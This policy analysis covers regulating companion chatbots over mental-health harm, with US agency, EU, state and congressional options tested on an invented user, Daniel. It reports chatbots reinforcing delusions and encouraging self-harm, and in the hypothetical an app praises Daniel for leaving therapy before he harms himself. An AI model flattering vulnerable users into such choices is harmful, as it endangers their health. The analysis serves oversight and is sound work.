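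The problem occurs in real conversations, not only in test scripts. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis of delusional users' chat logs, in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. But the researchers started with people who had delusions, so the logs can't show how often ChatGPT leads a healthy person to develop one.

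### Patients whose delusions grew

Psychiatrists have described individual patients in detail, but most of the cases have another possible explanation. *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman with no previous psychosis who spent a sleepless night asking GPT-4o about an AI version of her dead brother, but she had begun using the chatbot after a "36-hour sleep deficit". *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice, but drugs had set off his mania.

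*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. When she arrived at the hospital, she also had a fever and a racing heart, and had not slept at all for a week.

Case reports can show how a chatbot might worsen an illness and how severe the result can be, but they cannot establish that the chatbot worsened it, as the literature review *The Parallel Consultation* concluded about psychosis.

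Hospital records give a better idea of how often harm occurs. Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 181 notes about 126 patients and judged that 38 of them had suffered potentially harmful consequences, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Worsening delusions were the most common, with 11 cases.

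The 38 patients are about 0.07 percent of the total. The true figure could be much higher, because doctors record chatbot use only if they learn of it and think it matters. It could be lower, since some of the 38 might have deteriorated anyway. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, thinks the researchers saw only "the tip of the iceberg". But according to Aarhus University's *New research*, he and his colleagues emphasized that they had not shown a direct causal link, and they also found patients who used chatbots constructively.

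*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, October 2026) is a similar review of records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. According to *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026), chatbots were associated with worsening psychosis in a small fraction of patients, and 61 percent of the cases involved a first psychotic episode.

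People in their first episode of psychosis may be especially vulnerable, but their age makes this hard to establish. About 22 percent of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and psychosis most often begins at around that age, according to Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*. Many first episodes will therefore follow chatbot use by coincidence. To separate coincidence from cause, researchers would have to compare these patients with similar young people who did not use chatbots.

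### What a lawsuit can prove

Lawsuits offer details that researchers rarely get. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that Adam Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, according to Advocate Magazine. It also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software rated the self-harm risk of the last photograph he uploaded at 0 percent. If the allegations are true, OpenAI had the warning signs on its servers and its safeguards failed repeatedly.

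The same records can help the defense. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts predated his use of the chatbot. A court would have to decide whether he would have lived if ChatGPT had responded differently. The *Garcia* case against Character Technologies ended in a settlement without such a finding.

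More suits have followed. A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in June 2026 over her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

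Publicity or a promising legal theory can increase the number of lawsuits, so a rise does not show that the harm is becoming more common. Lawsuits are most useful to a regulator as a guide to what to request. If a complaint quotes internal test results, for example, the FTC can learn which documents exist.

### How an incident would reach an agency

Regulators rely on reports to detect patterns of harm, and each of the three US agencies collects them differently. A medical device maker must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals must report such deaths too. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

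Medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, but the maker of a companion chatbot that claims no medical purpose does not have to report a user's death. A psychiatrist could still send the FDA a voluntary report about ChatGPT, but the agency would first have to decide whether it had jurisdiction. Even for a therapy chatbot regulated as a device, "serious injury" means a life-threatening condition, permanent damage to the body or its functions, or a condition that needs treatment to prevent such damage. A suicide attempt would often meet that definition, but dependence usually would not.

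The CPSC estimates national injury figures from emergency department records at a sample of about 100 hospitals. Staff search the records for injuries involving consumer products. If a teenager takes an overdose after talking to a chatbot, the record will list the pills but probably not the conversation. The girl in Aquilina's report had been messaging a chatbot for three months, and her parents found the chat log only after confiscating her phone.

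Anyone can also report a dangerous product on SaferProducts.gov, the CPSC's public database. The CPSC sends a qualifying report to the manufacturer and then generally publishes it. To qualify, a report must concern a consumer product and describe an injury, illness or death, or a risk of one. Under Feldman's interpretation of injury, the agency could leave a complaint that a chatbot had deepened someone's paranoia out of the database.

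The FTC is the most likely of the three to record such a complaint. Its online form accepts complaints about almost any business, and the agency stores them in Consumer Sentinel, a database that law enforcement agencies can search. Wired reported in October 2025 that at least seven people had complained to the FTC of severe delusions, paranoia or emotional crises involving ChatGPT. Nobody checks these accounts medically, and seven complaints are very weak evidence of how many people had the same experience.

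| Reporting system | Therapy chatbot sold as a medical device | AI toy | Chatbot with no medical claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | Yes, for deaths and serious injuries | No | Only if someone reports voluntarily |
| CPSC hospital data | No | Only if the record mentions the toy | Almost never |
| SaferProducts.gov | No | Yes, for physical injury or a risk of it | Doubtful |
| FTC complaints | Yes | Yes | Yes |

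Other organizations keep lists of AI incidents, but some entries are unreliable. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that logged the Danish study. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), chatbots "can worsen symptoms". The explanation given for the listing is that their use had "directly led" to worse illness and even suicides. The Danish researchers had expressly declined to make that causal claim.

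Chatbot companies themselves have the most complete records. OpenAI's weekly rates are an example, but the company published them by choice and could stop.

### Matching the evidence to the standards

Under the FDA's standard, a company must show before sale that its product's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. No general-purpose or companion chatbot comes close to meeting this standard for treating an illness, and even a harmless one would fail without evidence of benefit. The trials of warm chatbots and word games found no lasting benefit, the Replika survey had no comparison group, and the Therabot trial tested a different product. The FDA's advisers also wanted developers to account for adverse events and missed danger signs, which trials of loneliness don't measure.

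The CPSC, by contrast, would itself have to show an unreasonable risk of injury, which depends on how severe the harm is and how likely. Suicide and psychosis are obviously severe, but nobody knows how likely chatbots are to cause them. Kirk and colleagues estimated a probability for attachment, but nobody has shown that it typically leads to serious illness. The CPSC could not write a convincing safety rule for all chatbots on this evidence, even if its jurisdiction were clear.

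The evidence comes closest to meeting the FTC's unfairness standard, because substantial injury need only be likely. The agency can also challenge a single practice without a national injury rate or a judgment on chatbots in general.

The strongest case would concern chatbots that agree with delusions or encourage self-harm when users are already delusional, manic or suicidal. Scripted tests and chat logs show that this happens, and the Danish records describe patients who seem to have become worse. These users also have difficulty protecting themselves, and the chatbot's behaviour has almost no benefit to weigh against the injury.

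OpenAI's own improvements would help the FTC. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations. Two months later, it estimated that an update had cut undesirable replies by 65 to 80 percent across several mental health categories, which suggests OpenAI could have avoided the earlier replies. The update also gives OpenAI a defense, because a court will normally issue an injunction under Section 13(b) only if a company is breaking the law or is about to.

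The evidence about teenagers is more limited than the public debate suggests. Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, and the average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial was about 40. Evidence about younger users comes largely from lawsuits and case reports. Even if teenagers can't reasonably avoid a manipulative design, the FTC would have to show that the design was likely to injure them.

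The evidence seems unlikely to meet the unfairness standard for healthy adults who are merely attached to a companion chatbot. The trials found more attachment but no measurable damage to mental health, and the year-long study found a tiny effect of uncertain direction. An agency could have a better chance with a deception case, which does not require proof of injury.

Companies may already hold data that would show whether chatbots cause harm to vulnerable users. When a company gives a safer model to some users before others, the two groups can be compared. If users with signs of psychosis who got the new model were less likely to show worsening delusions a month later than similar users still on the old one, that would be much better evidence than another case report. The FTC has the power to demand the data.

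## One chatbot without medical claims, taken through each regulator

This section uses an invented example to show the limits of each regulator. A company sells a companion app in the United States and the EU under the slogan "always there for you". Its terms of service state that the app is not for medical use. When a user mentions worry or low mood, the app offers coping exercises, such as slow breathing or writing down an anxious thought and questioning it.

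Daniel, a 38-year-old user, has depression. He sees a therapist every two weeks and takes an antidepressant. He starts talking to the app one winter, and soon he talks to it every night. After two months he tells the app that it understands him better than his therapist does and that he may stop going. The app replies that it is proud of him for trusting himself. He stops both the therapy and the antidepressant, and a month later he harms himself and spends a week in the hospital.

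### Where each regulator stops

The EU column of the table concerns a national market surveillance authority applying the General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR).

| Question | FDA | CPSC | FTC | EU authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover the app? | **Stops here.** There is no medical claim, and the exercises are weak evidence of a medical purpose | Doubtful, because an app may not be an "article" | Yes, because the company is in business | **May stop here.** The Commission counts apps as products, but only the EU courts can settle the point |
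| Does the harm count? | It would, as a risk to weigh against benefits | **Stops here at the latest.** The injury is physical, but words led to it | Yes, as a risk to health | Yes for self-harm, and probably for worsening depression |
| Who must prove what? | The company would have to prove safety and effectiveness before sale | The agency would have to prove a defect or an unreasonable risk | **Probably stops here.** The agency must prove a practice likely to cause substantial injury | The authority must show more than a minimal risk, but it can demand the company's risk analysis |
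| What could it order? | No sales without authorization | A warning, repair or refund | An end to the practice, usually with no fine for a first violation | A corrective update, a warning or withdrawal |

The FDA's best argument that the app is a device is that its exercises have users question anxious thoughts, a standard technique of cognitive behavioral therapy. Even if a court agreed, the agency's own policy might protect the company, as it protects apps that offer diagnosed patients a daily coping skill.

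Daniel's case fails Feldman's causation test because no physical characteristic of the app hurt him. The CPSC's refusal to consider psychological harm would not exclude his case, since his injury is physical.

The FTC could take the case further than the other two US agencies. The slogan is too vague to prove false, so the agency would have to show an unfair practice, which takes more than one bad reply. Its staff could send the app 200 versions of Daniel's message about leaving therapy and count how often the app approved. If it approved 150 times, that would be evidence of a pattern, but the FTC would still need a psychiatrist to testify that such replies are likely to injure people with depression. The company would argue that Daniel could have asked his doctor, but that argument is weaker when the user's illness affects his judgment.

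If the EU courts agree that an app is a product, the European authority has the easiest task. The disclaimer would not protect the company, because nightly conversations are a foreseeable use of a product called "always there for you".

### Changing one fact at a time

The case would change most if the company advertised that the app "relieves depression." That is a medical claim, so the FDA would gain jurisdiction and could act against the company for selling a device without authorization, whether or not the app contributed to Daniel's injury. The FTC would have a straightforward deception case unless the company already had good evidence for the claim. The CPSC would lose whatever authority it had, because a medical device is not a consumer product. In Europe, the case would pass mainly to the officials who supervise medical devices, and the company would probably have needed a notified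 body's approval before launch.

Suppose instead that the app tells Daniel it is a licensed therapist. This would help the FTC most, because it could then allege deception as well as unfairness. It would help the FDA less. According to an article on Mondaq, the agency's purview includes generative AI that diagnoses or treats psychiatric conditions, or substitutes for a mental health provider, but it is unsettled whether a chatbot's reply counts as its maker's statement of purpose. The CPSC's position would not change. Officials enforcing the EU's AI Act could call the false license claim a deceptive technique and link it to a clear decision, Daniel's choice to stop treatment.

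If the company puts the software in a plush bear, it can no longer argue that it doesn't sell an article. That resolves the CPSC's first question, but the agency would still stop at the second, because the injury came from the bear's words rather than its stuffing or battery. The change would help the European authority more, since a bear is clearly a product. EU toy law would apply only if the bear were meant for children under 14 to play with, so a bear for lonely adults would stay under the GPSR. The FDA and FTC would have much the same powers as before.

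If Daniel were 14, no US federal agency would gain jurisdiction, but the FTC would have a stronger argument that he could not reasonably avoid the injury. The federal children's privacy law would not help, because it protects only children under 13. In the EU, officials could also use the AI Act's ban on exploiting a person's age. His age would matter most under state law, because many states have written their strictest chatbot rules for minors.

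Company records showing knowledge of harm could help several regulators. A memo reporting that users keep quitting treatment and ending up in the hospital would help the FTC prove likely injury, and the company's silence about it might be a deceptive omission. The memo would help the FDA less, because the FDA needs evidence of a medical purpose. The CPSC still could not act, although a company that sold an ordinary consumer product would have to report such a danger immediately. In the EU, the company would struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

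### Three gaps

No official examines the original app before Daniel downloads it. Even in the EU, officials would see any risk analysis only if they asked for it. In the United States, none of the three federal laws requires the company to write one.

The company also has no duty under those laws to report what happened to Daniel. The hospital treats an injury and the therapist loses a patient, but the company has three months of messages, so only it could easily see the pattern if the same thing happened to 50 other users.

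The third gap is that no US agency has both clinical expertise and jurisdiction over the app. The FDA employs people who can evaluate a depression trial, but it has authority only over devices. The FTC has jurisdiction but would probably have to hire psychiatrists for the case. When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025, their chair, Ami Bhatt, said they would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the minutes (FDA, 2025). The experts best placed to advise on apps like Daniel's were therefore mainly discussing other products.

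### What the states require

States have moved faster than federal agencies. Legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By September, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

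The state laws don't depend on whether a chatbot is intended for medical use. California's SB 243, signed in 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, including those with a disclaimer of medical use. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business tools and other narrow functions. Those definitions could include general-purpose chatbots.

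All 12 laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. New York's companion law requires a reminder at least every three hours, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. All 12 also require a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to help, usually as a condition of offering the chatbot in the state.

Whether a crisis protocol would have helped Daniel depends on what he typed. If he wrote that he wanted to hurt himself, the app should have directed him to a crisis service. If he wrote only that he was leaving therapy, most of these laws would not have required the app to do anything. Oregon's law will require additional intervention, based on "clinical best practices and expertise", when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a referral. Tobey and colleagues found that Hawaii's is the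 only other law that refers, even indirectly, to clinical practice.

SB 243 comes closest to closing the reporting gap. From July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. That number would show how often the protocol worked, but it would omit users whose distress the app missed. People injured by a violation can also sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so if the company had no protocol, Daniel would not have to wait for an official to act.

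Most rules against emotional manipulation and dependence protect only minors. Connecticut bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to a minor if they could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. That is much stricter than requiring reasonable safeguards, because almost any language model is capable of a bad reply.

In September 2026, California enacted a law named after Adam Raine that limits minors' time with chatbots, requires safety plans and obliges companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the law. In October, New York's governor signed a law that bars 12 categories of unsafe features for minors, including chatbots that pretend to be human. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires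 companies to verify ages by more than one method, at least one of which must not rely on a government ID (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

At least eight more state laws cover only chatbots that are for mental health or present themselves that way. A 2025 Illinois law prohibits anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

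Illinois defines therapy to include services that improve a person's mental health, which might cover the exercises in Daniel's app. But the law exempts self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy, and the company would surely claim that exemption. The exemption would be much harder to claim if the app had called itself a licensed therapist, which several of the companion chatbot laws also forbid.

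Definitions have become a target for lobbying. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. An exemption for general-purpose assistants would leave out products that many people use for emotional support.

### Bills in Congress

The federal bills closest to passing are mostly about children. The House passed the KIDS Act 267 to 117 in June 2026. It would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The House left out a duty of care, which is central to the Senate's approach and would make online platforms design their products with children's safety as a primary consideration.

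A Senate committee has since advanced four bills of its own, which also deal with chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Neither package has become law.

Two other bipartisan proposals in the Senate concern chatbots specifically. The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support and companionship, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). According to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026), Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed parental safeguards and a ban on chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves or that engage them in romance. Either bill could help Daniel if he were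 14, but would do little for him as an adult.

### Whether federal law will override the states

Congress can override state laws with federal law, which is called preemption, but it has not done so for chatbots. The main federal attempts over the past year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

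President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some broadband funding to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". By June, it was negotiating a deal in which Congress would block state AI laws and pass online safety measures, including the Kids Online Safety Act and age verification, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026).

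The FTC proposed in July that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC is right, its theory applies poorly to companion chatbot laws, because the agency objects to laws that push companies to make their models less accurate, and requiring a chatbot to give a suicidal user a crisis number does not make it less accurate.

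The bills in Congress differ on how much state law they would leave in place. A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, was narrower. It would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but would have kept protections for minors and rules for companies that deploy AI.

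If a state required developers to report serious self-harm by adult users, the original bill might block that requirement, even though no federal duty covers Daniel's app. Trahan's revised plan of November 19 would avoid this by letting more protective state laws stand. Democrats take control of the House in January, which probably improves the revised plan's chances there. Until Congress passes something or a court rules otherwise, companies have to follow the state laws.

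### Five proposals for closing the gaps

The FDA could interpret intended use more broadly without waiting for Congress. Singh and colleagues support a change like this because people regularly use language models as mental health tools, whatever developers call them. They also argue that many developers deliberately choose words like "wellness" or "companionship" to avoid device rules. They think officials should give more weight to how a product works and how people use it.

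The article in Reason (2025) objects that a chatbot can be therapeutic without providing what the FDA considers treatment. Summarizing a conversation or suggesting a topic to think about might help someone, as a good friend might, and the companies say explicitly that this is not clinical care. Congress also wrote an exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software, which the FDA cannot remove by reinterpreting the law. A broad reading could also cover general-purpose chatbots, whose makers would then have to stop offering emotional support or prove that it works.

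The FDA shows little sign of wanting to regulate such a chatbot. In its August 2026 paper, as quoted by Innolitics, the agency said it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Its announcement linked the paper to the administration's priority of getting innovative products to market faster.

Congress could instead create a new FDA category for wellness chatbots. A company might have to register its product, test how it handles users in crisis, and report deaths and serious injuries, but not run a trial to prove that the product treats an illness. This would close all three gaps for Daniel's app at a much lower cost than full premarket review.

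According to Healthcare Dive, the American Medical Association asked Congress to bar chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions. It also asked Congress to have the FDA review any that do so as medical devices and clarify which tools count as general wellness products. According to AGG's *Paranoid Android*, which reviewed 116 public comments, some developers told the FDA that they favor separating wellness tools from tools that make clinical claims, with plain-language disclosures. Clinician groups wanted uniform federal definitions, including one for "therapy".

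The FDA may already have a small model for this exchange. In a pilot called TEMPO, it plans to leave some digital health devices under enforcement discretion while it gathers data on their real-world benefits and risks, according to the Congressional Research Service. A category for wellness chatbots could make similar data collection mandatory. The main danger is that users would mistake registration for approval. Someone like Daniel might trust the app more after reading that its maker had registered it with the FDA.

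If the CPSC had authority over psychological injury, its recall powers and duty to report would apply. Congress would have to change the definition of "risk of injury" and state that software is a consumer product. Changing only the definition would leave Daniel's app outside the law. This idea seems to have few active supporters, and Feldman is unlikely to be one. Even with new authority, the CPSC might achieve very little without new money and clinical staff.

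An FTC rule would fit the agency's existing jurisdiction better. It could prohibit specific practices, such as encouraging users to stop medical treatment or obstructing them when they try to leave, and companies could face penalties for a first violation. The FTC's usual rulemaking takes years, but Congress could authorize a faster procedure, as it did for children's privacy. The free-speech objection would remain, especially to a rule about what a chatbot may say. The FTC would also still lack clinical expertise, but it could have the FDA or the National Institutes of Health write the test for crisis replies.

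Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, prefers targeted safeguards, transparency and industry standards to blanket bans and age verification. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Ambrose worries that a patchwork of state laws will complicate compliance without protecting children much. A single federal rule would partly address this. Industry standards would be quicker, but a company that profits from long conversations has reason to ignore a voluntary standard that shortens them.

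A new agency could employ both clinicians and software engineers and have jurisdiction over every chatbot, so nobody would have to decide first whether Daniel's app is a device, an article or a service. The Senate draft would give the federal government a related power to block unsafe models. But a model could pass a safety review and still power a companion app that praises people for leaving therapy, because each company adds its own instructions and characters to the model. The agency would therefore have to examine finished products as well as models. It would also take years to set up and would overlap with the FDA on therapy chatbots and the FTC on advertising.

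Of the five, the new FDA category would cover Daniel's case most completely, and an FTC rule is probably the easiest to add to existing law. With both in place, the FDA could set the tests and receive incident reports while the FTC handled manipulative design and false claims.

### The risk of taking support away

Any of these regulators could do harm by removing an app that people value. Some Replika users said the app helped prevent their suicide, and some commenters in AGG's review thought AI tools with adequate safeguards could improve access to support in underserved areas. If officials shut down Daniel's app overnight, a widow who talks to it every evening would lose her companion because of a reply it sent to another user.

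Users would also go somewhere else. Withdrawing the app does more good than harm only if

H_app − H_next > B_app − B_next

H_app and B_app are the harm and benefit from the app, and H_next and B_next are the harm and benefit from whatever its users turn to next. Withdrawing the app looks attractive if they return to friends or therapists, but H_next may be higher than H_app if they move to a foreign app with no crisis protocol. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, and they would differ between Daniel and the widow.

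A narrow order depends less on these estimates. A regulator could require the company to stop the app from endorsing decisions to quit treatment, test the change on messages like Daniel's, and report serious incidents for two years. The widow could keep talking to the app. If the app kept failing the tests and the regulator had to withdraw it, the regulator could require the company to give users a month's notice, a copy of their conversations and a way to reach human help.
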